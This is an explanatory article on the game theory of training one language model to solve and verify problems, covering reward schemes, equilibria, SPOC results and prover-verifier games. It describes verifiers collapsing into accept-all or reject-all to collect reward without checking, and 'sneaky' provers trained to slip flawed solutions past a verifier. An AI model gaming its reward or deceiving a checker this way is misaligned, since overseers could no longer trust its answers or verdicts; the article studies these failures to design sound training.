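# Training one model to solve and to verify: when the rewards have a unique equilibrium of correct answers and correct checks

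## Two roles, one model, and the game theory needed

Some developers now train one large language model both to solve problems and to judge whether proposed solutions are correct. The model produces an answer as the solver, and as the verifier it gives a verdict on an answer, usually accept or reject. Training uses reinforcement learning, in which each output earns a numerical reward, and the reward for one role may depend on what the model does in the other. Some researchers therefore analyse the two roles as players in a game. They ask whether the rewards allow only one stable outcome, and whether the answers and the verdicts are both correct in it.

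Proposals differ mainly in where the reward comes from. One approach grades both roles against a known true answer. Another sets the roles against each other by rewarding the solver for persuading the verifier and the verifier for being right. Others try to do without the true answer by rewarding agreement. All of them use the same few ideas from machine learning and game theory.

### Reinforcement learning with an answer key

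A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, determine a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. The same model can therefore write different solutions to the same problem. Reinforcement learning researchers usually call such a model a policy, a rule that assigns probabilities to outputs given an input.

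Training uses this variation. The software samples several outputs for one problem, scores each, and changes the weights slightly. *ReSyn* (2026) describes this change as making rewarded solutions more likely and incorrect ones less likely. The software then moves on to the next problem, repeating the process many thousands of times.

A common recipe compares the outputs with one another. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, sampled eight answers to each mathematics problem and computed for each answer an "advantage",

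$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma},$$

where $r_i$ is the reward of answer $i$, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the eight rewards. Suppose two of the eight are correct and earn 1, and the other six earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The update pushes up the probability of the tokens in the two correct answers and pushes down the rest, with a cap on how far a single step can go. If all eight are correct, or all eight wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

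To make chatbots agreeable, developers commonly train a second model to predict which responses people prefer, and use its predictions as the reward. For mathematics and programming, they can instead check the output against an external answer key, such as the known final answer to a mathematics problem or a suite of tests that a program must pass. The reward is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) calls this simpler method the de facto one in those fields.

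A problem from a standard mathematics test asks for the number $a$, given that the positive integers $a < b < 2009$ form a geometric sequence with an integer ratio. Since 2009 = 41 × 7 × 7, the answer is 41, and the answer key needs to contain only that number. *Boosting LLM Reasoning via Spontaneous Self-Correction* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) includes a response to this problem in which the trained model mistakes 2009 for a prime number and repeats itself for pages. The key is enough to deny reward to any attempt that ends in a number other than 41, but it doesn't help locate the mistake.

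Such a crude reward is useful because it is "not directly manipulable by the policy", as *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) puts it. The model can raise its reward by matching the key, but it cannot change the key. However, many tasks have no exact reference answer, and where one exists, checking against it may not be enough, because a lucky guess of 41 gets the same reward as a derivation. A mathematical proof has no final answer to compare, so the Chinese company DeepSeek trained *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) to both write and verify proofs, alternating between improving the verification and using it to improve the proofs.

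### One set of weights in two roles

Chen and colleagues apply the recipe above unchanged to checking. The model now receives a problem and one of its own answers, and outputs a verdict. The right verdict is determined automatically by whether the answer matches the answer key. For example, the verifier earns its reward by rejecting an attempt at the 2009 problem that ends with the answer 1. If most of the answers in a batch are wrong, a verifier can do well by rejecting everything, so Chen and colleagues give it equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers.

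The two roles can share a single set of weights, called a shared policy. The model's role depends on its context, the text already in front of it when it starts to write. It writes a solution when the context ends with a problem, and a verdict when the context ends with a solution and a request to assess it. In SPOC, the method of Zhao and colleagues, one prompt asks for both, and the model alternates between attempts and yes-or-no verdicts on them until a verdict is yes. Because both roles use the same weights, an update computed from the verifier's reward also changes the solver, and vice versa.

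One reason to train a single model for both roles is that a separate verifier needs its own computing power, memory and training data, as Singh, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *V1*. But sharing a model leaves fewer outputs for solutions. In their experiments, each problem was allotted eight sampled outputs, which the two-role model had to divide into four solutions and four verdicts, while a model that only solved could use all eight for solutions.

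The other part concerns which mistakes the verifier practises on. A solver's errors change as it trains. According to the survey *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (2025), training a verifier against a fixed solver creates a bottleneck, because a verifier that learns from poor samples may overfit to them. With a shared policy, the verifier can practise on solutions the solver has just produced for its own training. Singh and colleagues tested whether this matters. They trained one copy of a four-billion-parameter model to check solutions it was producing at that moment, and another to check solutions the model had written before training began. The first copy did better on all three programming benchmarks when it used its own judgments to pick among several attempts. The test covered only one small model and one kind of task, but it isolated the effect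 of training the verifier on current solutions.

Chen and colleagues found that training a model only to solve problems does not reliably make it better at checking solutions. After this training, one of their three models became worse at judging solutions (55% correct, down from 60%), and the smallest hardly changed. Singh and colleagues cite earlier evidence of another problem, that models used as verifiers tend to accept their own solutions, including wrong ones.

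### Players, payoffs and equilibria

Once each role has its own reward, the situation has the form of a game. The textbook *Multiagent Systems* (Shoham and Leyton-Brown, 2009) gives the standard definition of a game, which consists of players, a set of actions for each player, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. A strategy is a player's way of choosing an action, either one fixed action or a set of probabilities over several. In training, the players are the solver and the verifier, and each player's payoff is its average reward. The solver's strategy is how it answers each problem. The verifier's strategy must cover every answer it could receive, including answers the solver never gives.

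A payoff table fully describes a game between two players with two actions each. In an example from Shoham and Leyton-Brown, two drivers approach each other in a country without traffic rules, and each must pick a side of the road. The first number in each cell is driver 1's payoff, and the second is driver 2's.

| | Driver 2 keeps left | Driver 2 keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| **Driver 1 keeps left** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
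| **Driver 1 keeps right** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

A best reply is a strategy that gives a player at least as high a payoff as any other, given what the other player does. The best reply to a driver who keeps left is to keep left. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which each is a best reply to the other, so neither player can gain by changing alone. Both drivers keeping left is an equilibrium, and so is both keeping right. In a third equilibrium, each driver chooses a side by tossing a fair coin. Against a driver who does this, either side gives an average payoff of one half, so neither driver gains by switching. This equilibrium is worse for both drivers than the other two. The payoffs alone do not determine which equilibrium the drivers will reach.

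Other payoffs do determine the outcome. In *An introduction to game theory*, Osborne (2002) describes two friends on a joint project who would each rather goof off, whatever the other does.

| | Friend 2 works hard | Friend 2 goofs off |
|---|---|---|
| **Friend 1 works hard** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Friend 1 goofs off** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If friend 2 works hard, friend 1 gets 3 by goofing off and 2 by working. If friend 2 goofs off, friend 1 gets 1 by goofing off and 0 by working. Goofing off is therefore a dominant strategy, one that gives a higher payoff than every alternative whatever the other player does. The same holds for friend 2. When each player has a dominant strategy, there can be only one Nash equilibrium, because both players use best replies in an equilibrium and a dominant strategy is the only best reply to anything the other player does. Randomising does not add another equilibrium,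 because putting any probability on the inferior action lowers a player's average payoff.

The argument requires the best action to earn strictly more than any other. If two actions tie for the highest reward, both are best replies, which can allow extra equilibria. In the extreme case, a role's reward does not depend on its own output, so every output is a best reply.

Shoham and Leyton-Brown note that dominant strategies are rare in games that arise naturally but matter a good deal in games that experts design. A solver and a verifier in training play a designed game, because the developer writes their payoffs.

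Self-play is training in which one model plays every role, so it always faces opponents or partners at its own level. AlphaZero, for example, mastered chess and shogi by playing against itself. Chess is zero-sum, meaning that one side's gain is the other's loss, and both sides have the same task. Zhao and colleagues also use the term for their shared policy, but add that their roles are not symmetrical. A solver and a verifier do different jobs, and under some reward schemes both can win.

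### Three questions to keep apart

To say that a training scheme "has the right equilibrium" can mean several things.

It can mean that a good equilibrium exists: if the model were already answering and checking correctly, neither role could earn more by doing something else. The mathematician John Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one equilibrium, provided players may randomise, but that equilibrium need not be a good one. The two friends' game has exactly one equilibrium, and in it both are worse off than if both had worked.

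It can also mean that the good equilibrium is the only one. The stag hunt is Osborne's example of a game where this fails. Two hunters catch a stag, worth 2 to each, if both pursue it, while either can catch a hare, worth 1, alone. Both hunting the stag is an equilibrium, but so is both chasing hares, since a hunter who switches to the stag alone gets nothing. An equilibrium only requires that no player can gain by changing alone, so two players can be in one even when both would do better by changing together.

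Solvers and verifiers can get stuck in the same way. Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, studied a verifier that wants the right answer to a yes-or-no question and a prover, their word for a solver that argues for "yes" regardless of the truth. When both settle their strategies at the same time, before seeing the question, a reliable way of proving and checking is always an equilibrium. But so is an outcome in which the verifier ignores the prover altogether. The prover then has no reason to send useful messages, and the verifier has no reason to start reading useless ones. (Anil and colleagues avoid this by having the verifier commit first.)

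Even if a good equilibrium exists, training may not find it. As Osborne notes, Nash's theory does not describe the path players take to an equilibrium. Reinforcement learning moves in small steps from the model's starting point, which can determine which equilibrium it reaches. In the stag hunt, pursuing the stag gives an average reward of twice the probability that the other hunter also pursues it, while pursuing the hare always gives 1. Two learners will therefore drift towards the stag if they each begin by choosing it 60% of the time, but towards the hare if they begin at 40%.

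Uniqueness rules out settling in a wrong equilibrium, but it does not guarantee that training reaches the right one. A payoff table treats "answer correctly" as an action the player can select. A model facing a hard problem can only sample attempts, and if all eight are wrong, all eight advantages are zero, even if answering correctly is the dominant strategy.

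## The case for grading both roles against the true answer

The simplest way to reward a solver and a verifier is to grade each against the answer key, independently of the other. The solver then earns its reward for a correct solution even if the verifier rejects it, and the verifier earns its reward for catching a mistake even though the solver has failed. Zhao and colleagues give a game-theoretic argument for this arrangement in their work on SPOC, presented at a 2025 workshop on AI for mathematics. They argue that these rewards have only one Nash equilibrium, in which the solutions and the verdicts are both correct, and that two looser reward schemes lack this property.

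### How SPOC works

In SPOC, the model alternates between solutions and verdicts until a verdict is yes. Each solution is one message, and each verdict, with a short comment before it, is another. The model does this in one continuous response, whereas earlier self-correction methods relied on extra prompts to make a model recheck its work. On a test of 500 problems, the smallest trained model sometimes took six rounds of solving and checking, and the larger ones never took more than three.

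Zhao and colleagues treat the exchange as a turn-based game. The solver moves first, the verifier moves after reading the solution, and the solver moves again if the verifier rejects it.

In the response to the problem about a geometric sequence ending in 2009, the first solution gave 1 and the verifier rejected it. The second solution factorised 2009 correctly and gave 41, which the verifier accepted. If every message earned 1 for being correct, the first solution would earn nothing and the other three messages would earn 1 each. But the verifier gave a wrong reason for its rejection. It objected to the solver's assumption that the square of the ratio must divide 2009, which is a correct assumption because 2009 is $a$ times that square. The solver's mistake was to treat 2009 as prime. Grading against an answer key checks the verdict but not the reason for it, so a verifier can earn full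 reward with a bad argument, much as a solver can with a lucky guess.

Training has two stages. The first is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce example texts that the starting model helps to write. For each problem, the software samples several solutions and grades them with the answer key, skipping problems on which all of them are right or all are wrong. It then shows the model a wrong solution next to a correct one and asks it to explain the error in at most two sentences. One kind of example contains the wrong solution, the explanation with a "no" verdict, and the correct solution. The other kind contains a correct solution followed by a "yes". The instructions forbid any hint that the model compared two solutions, so the example reads as if the model had found the error unaided. The procedure looks for both kinds of example on each problem, so this stage trains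 the model to accept solutions as well as reject them.

The second stage, reinforcement learning, scores each message separately, because a single score for the whole response would give a wrong first solution the same credit as the verdict that caught it. Zhao and colleagues use two training algorithms. RAFT samples several responses to a problem, keeps the one with the best final solution, and trains the model on that response alone. It skips problems whose samples contain nothing correct. Their variant of RLOO learns from every response and computes a separate advantage for each message, comparing first solutions with other first solutions and first verdicts with other first verdicts. The main results for ordinary chat models and the comparison of reward schemes come from RAFT.

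Both stages depend on the answer key being correct, because a wrong entry would reward a wrong solution and then penalise the verifier for rejecting it. Zhao and colleagues therefore left out two large parts of their collection of training problems because no human had validated the answers.

### Three ways to pay the solver and the verifier

The equilibrium argument concerns a single round, with one solution and one verdict on it. In Corr, the scheme Zhao and colleagues favour, each role earns 1 for being correct and 0 otherwise. The solver's payoff comes first in each cell.

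| Corr | Verdict correct | Verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Solution correct** | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| **Solution wrong** | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |

In the bottom left cell, the verifier correctly rejects a wrong solution and earns 1, while the solver earns 0.

They compare this with a scheme called Last, which pays only the solver:

| Last | Verdict correct | Verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Solution correct** | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
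| **Solution wrong** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

and with a scheme called All, which pays both roles whenever the solution is correct:

| All | Verdict correct | Verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Solution correct** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| **Solution wrong** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

To find the equilibria, let $p$ be the probability that the solver's solution is correct and $q$ the probability that the verifier's verdict is correct. Under Corr, the average payoffs are

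$$u_{\text{solver}} = p, \qquad u_{\text{verifier}} = q.$$

The solver's payoff rises with $p$ whatever the value of $q$, and the verifier's payoff rises with $q$ whatever the value of $p$. Correctness is therefore strictly dominant for each role, and $p = q = 1$ is the only equilibrium. Under Corr, the dominant actions lead to the best cell in the table for both roles, whereas those of the two friends with a joint project led to an outcome that both disliked.

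The solver's payoff is $p$ under both Last and All, so it still does best with $p = 1$. The verifier's payoff is 0 under Last and $p$ under All. Neither depends on $q$, so the verifier cannot raise its reward by judging well. Every value of $q$ from 0 to 1 is therefore a best reply and forms an equilibrium with $p = 1$. In one of these infinitely many equilibria, every solution is correct and the verifier misjudges all of them.

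All may look like the cooperative choice, because both roles profit from the same event. Within a single round, however, the verifier can do nothing to bring that event about. (Over several rounds it can, since a rejection gives the solver another attempt, and the analysis then depends on how the rewards add up.)

Besides having a unique equilibrium, Corr has the practical advantage of giving each role an ordinary learning problem. Each role gets more reward by being right more often, and neither has to anticipate how the other will behave. The argument doesn't depend on who moves first or what either player believes about the other.

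### A verifier that accepts everything

The table for Corr treats "verdict correct" as a single action the verifier can pick, but a real verifier can only accept or reject the solution it is given. Its strategy is therefore a rule that assigns a verdict to every solution it might receive.

Zhao and colleagues do not analyse the larger game that results, so the steps below extend their argument and are not part of it. Suppose for simplicity that there are only two possible solutions, one correct and one wrong. The verifier then has four rules to choose from, and Corr gives these payoffs:

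| | Judge each correctly | Always accept | Always reject | Misjudge each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct solution** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| **Wrong solution** | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |

The solver should still give the correct solution, which earns 1 in every column. If it always does, the verifier earns 1 either by judging correctly or by accepting everything. Both rules are best replies, as is any random mixture of the two. The equilibrium is no longer unique, and Corr too has infinitely many equilibria.

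Judging correctly never earns less than accepting everything and sometimes earns more. Shoham and Leyton-Brown call this weak dominance, but uniqueness required strict dominance.

Corr is still better than Last and All in this larger game. In all of its equilibria the solver is correct and the verifier accepts the solution, whereas under Last or All the verifier might reject it. Corr leaves open only how the verifier would respond to a wrong solution, but catching wrong solutions is the main reason to have a verifier. A verifier that accepts everything makes no mistakes when the solver is always correct, but it would miss every error on harder problems or in another model's answers.

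Game theorists have a standard way of excluding such equilibria. Shoham and Leyton-Brown describe a brother and sister who must share two identical presents. The brother proposes a split, and if the sister refuses it, neither gets anything. Suppose her strategy is to refuse any split that does not give her both presents. The brother then gets nothing whatever he proposes, so offering her both is a best reply, and the pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium. But this equilibrium depends on a threat that she would have no reason to carry out, because if he did propose one present each, refusing would leave her with none.

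A subgame-perfect equilibrium rules this out by requiring the players to act optimally from every point in the game onwards, including points that their strategies never lead to. The part of the game that starts at such a point is a subgame. Under Corr, every possible solution begins a small subgame in which the verifier makes one decision. If the solution is wrong, rejecting earns 1 and accepting earns 0, so "always accept" fails the test even if no wrong solution ever arrives. Judging every solution correctly is the only rule that passes, and the solver's best reply to it is a correct solution. The claim of Zhao and colleagues therefore holds for subgame-perfect equilibrium. (A problem may have many correct solutions that earn the same reward, so the equilibrium is unique as regards correctness and not as regards wording.)

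The game theorist Reinhard Selten, who introduced this refinement, showed in *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games* (1975) that a payoff table is not enough to tell whether an equilibrium satisfies it, because the table leaves out the order of moves.

Reinforcement learning, however, adjusts the weights according to rewards that the model actually earned, rather than searching for subgame-perfect equilibria. A wrong solution that the solver never writes therefore has no effect on the weights. Training rules out "always accept" only if the verifier keeps receiving wrong solutions. If the solver errs with probability $\varepsilon$, judging correctly earns 1 on average and always accepting earns $1 - \varepsilon$, so even a small error rate makes correct judging the better rule. Selten's 1975 paper turned this idea into a stricter refinement, the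 trembling-hand perfect equilibrium, in which each strategy must remain a best reply when the other player occasionally slips. Shoham and Leyton-Brown call it debatable whether these slips represent real mistakes or are a mathematical device, but a language model does make real mistakes in training.

This gives defenders of Corr a good reply. Many solutions are wrong early in training. The smallest Llama model in the SPOC experiments began with 52% of its answers correct on the 500-problem test, so a verifier that accepted everything would earn little more than half of the available reward. The verifier has to learn to reject wrong answers long before the solver could make rejection unnecessary, and it is never rewarded later for losing that ability.

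Suppose the verifier accepts all eight first solutions to a problem, of which six are correct and two are wrong. The six right verdicts earn 1 and the two wrong ones earn 0. Their advantages are about 0.6 and −1.7 respectively, so the update strongly discourages accepting the wrong solutions. If all eight solutions are correct, every verdict has an advantage of zero. As the solver improves, fewer updates train the verifier to reject wrong solutions, and it keeps that skill only to the extent that other updates don't change it.

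RAFT may make these lessons even rarer. When the verifier accepts a wrong solution, the response ends with a wrong final answer, and RAFT selects a better response if one is available. The mistaken acceptance then drops out of the training data without penalizing the verifier. The wrong solutions that remain are mainly those the verifier rejected before the solver went on to succeed. This is an inference from the algorithm that Zhao and colleagues did not test, but it fits their finding that the verifier in the trained 70-billion-weight Llama-3.1 model accepted most of the wrong solutions it checked.

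There is also a difficulty with assuming that the verifier can judge perfectly if only it wants to. Suppose it accepts 80% of correct solutions and has a false acceptance rate of 40%, meaning that it also accepts 40% of the incorrect ones. If a share $c$ of the solver's answers is correct, the verifier's average reward for following its own judgement is

$$0.8c + 0.6(1 - c),$$

compared with $c$ for always accepting and $1 - c$ for always rejecting. Following its judgement pays best while $c$ is between one third and three quarters. Below one third the verifier earns more by rejecting everything, and above three quarters it earns more by accepting everything. So "always accept" can become the best reply well before the solver is perfect. To avoid this the verifier has to improve along with the solver. When 90% of answers are correct, a verifier with the same false acceptance rate should follow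 its judgement only if it wrongly rejects fewer than about 7% of correct solutions.

The lower threshold matters too, because it means that having many wrong solutions can do harm. *RL Tango* (2025), from researchers at MIT and the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab, describes this failure in a system that trained two separate models and rewarded the verifier for matching the key, much as Corr does. The solver's early solutions were mostly wrong, and the verifier quickly collapsed to rejecting everything, "a trivial but locally stable solution". The researchers fixed this by giving more weight to verdicts on whichever kind of solution was rarer. *Critique to Verify* (2025) describes a related problem in a verifier trained on its own. When about 75% of the training solutions were wrong, the verifier learned to earn reward without properly checking them. Training on equal numbers of correct and wrong solutions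 solved the problem.

Equal numbers of correct and wrong solutions help because always accepting and always rejecting then both score one half on average, so a verifier that is even slightly better than chance scores more by using its judgement. Once the solver seldom errs, the wrong solutions must come from harder problems, earlier versions of the model or other models. Corr's reward table does not guarantee a competent verifier by itself, because training also needs a suitable mix of solutions.

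### What the accuracy results support

Zhao and colleagues tested SPOC on Meta's open-weight Llama models. The number before the B in each model's name is its size in billions of weights. The tests were MATH500, which has 500 competition-style problems, and two smaller sets from American mathematics contests, AMC23 with 40 problems and AIME24 with 30. The table shows the percentage of correct final answers before and after training.

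| Starting model | MATH500 | AMC23 | AIME24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama-3.1-8B** | 52.2 → 61.0 | 22.5 → 32.5 | 3.3 → 6.7 |
| **Llama-3.1-70B** | 65.8 → 77.4 | 32.5 → 52.5 | 16.7 → 23.3 |
| **Llama-3.3-70B** | 75.6 → 77.8 | 57.5 → 70.0 | 26.7 → 23.3 |

The two Llama-3.1 models gained 8.8 and 11.6 percentage points on MATH500, which is too much to attribute to chance. The newer Llama-3.3 model started out better and gained only 2.2 points. It also solved one fewer problem on AIME24, so Zhao and colleagues' claim that SPOC beats every starting model on every test is not quite right. Repeating both training stages added little on MATH500, raising the 8B model from 61.0% to 62.0% and the Llama-3.1-70B model from 77.4% to 77.6%.

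Fine-tuning on the paired examples brought Llama-3.1 8B only to 53.8%, so reinforcement learning provided most of its gain. Llama-3.1 70B had already reached 74.8% after fine-tuning.

Most of the improvement was in first attempts. The trained 8B model answered 59.0% of the MATH500 problems correctly on the first try. Second attempts corrected 18 wrong answers but made 8 correct answers wrong, raising accuracy to 61.0%. For the 70B model, second attempts added 0.4 points. Zhao and colleagues see this as the behaviour their equilibrium predicts, since a solver that starts with correct answers leaves nothing to correct. One would also expect these numbers if the solver had simply improved with practice and the verifier had contributed little.

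Without such training, self-correction can lower accuracy. Zhao and colleagues also told the untrained models that their solution might contain an error and asked them to fix it. Accuracy on MATH500 fell from 52.2% to 39.4% for the 8B model and from 65.8% to 54.2% for the 70B model. When the models received this kind of request only after a wrong answer, accuracy instead rose to 57.0% and 72.2%. The models could make some use of a reliable verdict but could not produce one themselves, which is a reason to reward verdicts in training.

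The paper's most striking gain greatly overstates the benefit of SPOC. A Llama-based 8B model that DeepSeek had already trained to reason at length rose from 62.6% to 87.2% on MATH500 after training with SPOC and RLOO. But the 62.6% was measured with Llama's standard chat format. With DeepSeek's own format, the same model scored 88.9% without any SPOC training. The 70B version shows the same pattern on MATH500, scoring 94.6% after SPOC and 94.3% without it in DeepSeek's format. On AIME24, however, the 70B model with SPOC kept a lead of about three problems.

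All of these MATH500 scores are below the state of the art, the highest by less than two points. The best model had reached 96.4% by January 2026, according to the *MATH 500* page of Vals AI, a company that tests language models. Vals AI has stopped running new models on the test because it no longer distinguishes between them. The scores are useful here only for comparing training methods applied to the same starting model.

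In one such comparison, Zhao and colleagues trained the 8B model with each of the three reward schemes. The results bear directly on the equilibrium argument and are given below as numbers of problems solved, converted from percentages.

| Reward scheme | MATH500 (of 500) | AMC23 (of 40) | AIME24 (of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No training** | 261 (52.2%) | 9 | 1 |
| **Corr** | 305 (61.0%) | 13 | 2 |
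| **Last** | 299 (59.8%) | 11 | 3 |
| **All** | 292 (58.4%) | 14 | 2 |

Last does worse than Corr on two of the three tests. All does worse than Corr on one test, better on another and equally well on the third, though Zhao and colleagues write that it also does worse on two. They conclude that the comparison highlights the importance of optimising solutions and verdicts together.

The differences are too small for that. A test of 500 problems is a sample from the many problems that could have been on it, and another sample would have given a somewhat different score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the usual formula for the standard error, a measure of how far a score typically strays for this reason. For a share $s$ of correct answers on $n$ problems it is

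$$\sqrt{\frac{s(1-s)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.61 \times 0.39}{500}} \approx 0.022,$$

or 2.2 percentage points for Corr. A difference between two scores contains the error of both. If the errors were independent, its standard error would be about 3.1 points, more than Corr's lead of 1.2 points over Last or of 2.6 points over All.

The errors are not independent, because all three models answered the same problems and probably found many of the same ones hard. For this reason, Miller recommends comparing two models problem by problem, which usually gives a smaller standard error. The published totals lack the detail for that comparison, but they are enough to calculate how much two models could differ before a lead stopped being significant. Corr's lead of 13 problems over All would pass the conventional 95% test only if there were no more than about 44 problems that only one of the two models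 solved. For the lead of 6 problems over Last, the limit is about 9.

The two contest sets add almost no evidence. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) point out that a single problem changes the score by 2.5 points on AMC23 and 3.3 points on AIME24. They ran nine models 20 times each, changing only the random seed (the number from which a computer generates its random choices), and found standard deviations of 5 to 15 points. Zhao and colleagues avoided this kind of variation by always taking the most probable next token. But training also involves chance, and they report only one score for each reward scheme, so another training run with the same rewards might have changed the ranking of the schemes.

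The comparison supports the claim that most of the gain on MATH500 does not require a reward for verdicts. Last gained 7.6 points, compared with Corr's 8.8, without rewarding the verifier, and All gained 6.2 points while rewarding the verifier for something it did not control.

Even a much larger experiment of this kind would test the equilibrium claim only indirectly. The three schemes differ in how they reward verdicts, but the comparison measures final answers. Verdicts affect those answers at test time only by determining whether the solver tries again, and under Corr second attempts added two points. The theory also does not predict that verdicts must deteriorate under Last or All, only that the reward will not correct them if they do. Since all three models first learned to check from the paired examples, and training limits how far a model can move from its starting point, the verifier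 could remain fairly good under any of the schemes. A direct test would repeat the training several times, give the verifiers from all three schemes the same balanced set of correct and wrong solutions, and compare how many verdicts each gets right.

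## The case for opposing the roles and letting the verifier commit first

Grading both roles against the answer key teaches a verifier to reject wrong solutions only while the solver still produces them. Another approach rewards a model for getting wrong solutions past the verifier, so that the verifier keeps seeing them as the solver improves. This approach grew out of the prover-verifier game, which Anil and colleagues proposed in 2021 and researchers at OpenAI adapted to language models in 2024. In this game, the same payoffs can lead to good or bad equilibria, depending on which player commits to a strategy first.

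### A prover that always argues for yes

The game draws on the theory of interactive proofs, in which a powerful but untrustworthy prover tries to convince a trustworthy verifier that has little computing power. The verifier can benefit from the prover's work because checking is often easier than solving. For example, a very large sudoku may take an enormous search to solve, but a completed grid is quick to check.

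In Anil and colleagues' game, the prover reads a yes-or-no question and sends a message, and the verifier reads both and assigns a probability to "yes". The verifier is rewarded for being right and the prover for getting the verifier to answer "yes", so their rewards align when the correct answer is yes and conflict when it is no.

A good verifier must be complete and sound. Let $f(x)$ be the true answer to question $x$, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, and let $v(x, m)$ be the verifier's answer after it reads message $m$. The verifier is complete if every question with $f(x) = 1$ has some message $m$ that makes $v(x, m) = 1$. It is sound if $v(x, m) = 0$ for every question with $f(x) = 0$ and every possible message. A verifier that always says no is sound but not complete, and the reverse is true of one that always says yes.

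### Eight orders of play

A strategy in this game is a rule for handling any question, in practice a trained set of weights. The players can choose their strategies at the same time, or one can commit first and the other respond. The question can arrive before, between or after these choices, which gives eight possible orders. For each order, Anil and colleagues worked out whether every complete and sound way of proving and checking is an equilibrium, and whether every equilibrium is complete and sound.

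| Order of events | Complete and sound play is an equilibrium | Every equilibrium is complete and sound | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both players, question | Yes | No | Verifier ignores the prover |
| Verifier, prover, question | Yes | Yes | Nothing |
| Verifier, question, prover | Yes | Yes | Nothing |
| Prover, verifier, question | No | No | Prover withholds information |
| Question, both players | No | No | Trivial verifier |
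| Question, verifier, prover | No | No | Trivial verifier |
| Question, prover, verifier | No | No | Trivial verifier |
| Prover, question, verifier | No | No | Trivial verifier |

In the last four orders, the verifier chooses its rule after receiving the question. It can then choose "always say yes" if the answer is yes and "always say no" otherwise. Such a verifier is right about that one question even though it can't check anything. Training avoids this by fitting one set of weights to many questions.

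If the prover commits first and the question comes last, the prover does best by sending useless messages. In Anil and colleagues' setup, the verifier tries to minimise the negative logarithm of the probability it assigns to the true answer, and the prover tries to minimise the negative logarithm of the probability the verifier assigns to "yes". Suppose that half of the answers are yes and that the verifier sees only the message. If the prover commits to informative messages, the verifier will learn to assign "yes" a probability of zero whenever the answer is no, which makes the prover's loss infinite. If the prover instead commits to sending the same message every time, the verifier does best by assigning "yes" a probability of one half, and the prover's loss is only $\log 2$. Anil and colleagues call this failure "flood-the-zone", after the political tactic of spreading so much misinformation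 that people cannot tell what is true. If the prover's payoff were the probability of "yes" rather than its logarithm, it would average one half with either kind of message, and the prover would have no reason to prefer useless ones.

A simplified version of an example from Anil and colleagues shows why the simultaneous game has both a good and a bad equilibrium. The correct answer is yes half the time, and a valid proof exists only when it is yes. The verifier sees only the prover's message. The prover's payoff, given first, is the probability that the verifier answers yes, and the verifier's payoff is the probability that it is right.

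| | Verifier says yes only to a proof | Verifier tosses a coin |
|---|---|---|
| **Prover sends a proof when there is one** | ½, 1 | ½, ½ |
| **Prover never sends a proof** | 0, ½ | ½, ½ |

The top left cell is an equilibrium because the prover would do worse by withholding proofs and the verifier would do worse by ignoring them. The same argument holds in general. If the verifier is complete and sound and the prover supplies the right proofs, the verifier makes no errors, so it cannot improve. The prover cannot improve either, because it already gets a yes wherever it can get one.

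But the bottom right cell is also an equilibrium. If only the prover starts sending proofs, the verifier still guesses at random. If only the verifier starts requiring proofs, it receives none, always outputs "no" and is still right only half the time.

Letting the verifier commit first removes the bad equilibrium, because the prover then adapts to whatever rule the verifier chooses. If the verifier commits to accepting only proofs, the prover's best reply is to send proofs, and the verifier's payoff is 1, compared with ½ if it commits to the coin. Game theorists call the result of this order of play a Stackelberg equilibrium, here a verifier-leading one.

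To prove the general case, suppose that at least one complete and sound rule is available to the verifier. If the verifier commits to it, the prover's best reply is to send a convincing proof whenever the answer is yes, and no message will convince the verifier when the answer is no. The verifier then makes no errors. Suppose instead that the verifier commits to a rule that is not both complete and sound. If the rule is incomplete, there is some question whose answer is yes but for which no message can convince the verifier, so it gets that question wrong. If the rule is unsound, some message can fool the verifier about a question whose answer is no, and the prover will send that message. Either way the verifier sometimes errs, so it would have done better to commit to a complete and sound rule. Every verifier-leading equilibrium must therefore be complete and sound, provided the question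 arrives after the verifier has committed.

The proof relies on a prover that finds every weakness, because a weakness that no prover exploits doesn't reduce the verifier's reward. Anil and colleagues therefore tested their verifiers by freezing the weights and training the prover further. In one task, a small image contained a plus sign that was either red or blue, and the prover always argued for blue. The verifier could inspect only part of the image, so it needed the prover's message to know where to look. It rejected all the false claims of the further-trained prover, and about 99% when a program optimised the messages directly to fool it. A verifier trained alongside a fully cooperative prover accepted every false claim. These figures come from the best of four training runs, at the point where the verifier performed best, so they are better evidence of what the game can produce than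 of its usual result.

### Helpful and sneaky provers

The prover in the original game argues for a fixed answer, but a model that solves mathematics problems has to choose its answer. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) adapted the game for such a model in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*. They wanted solutions to be legible, meaning that a person or a weaker model could easily check them. When they trained a model only to get the right final answers to grade-school problems, its solutions became longer and eventually almost unintelligible.

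In their version, one language model plays two kinds of prover, depending on its prompt. The helpful prover should write a correct solution that convinces the verifier. The sneaky prover should write a convincing but wrong solution, and is prompted to include a subtle flaw that changes the answer. The verifier is a separate, smaller model that gives each solution a score $v$ between 0 and 1. Half of the solutions it sees come from each prover, and its loss depends on how well its scores match the answer key.

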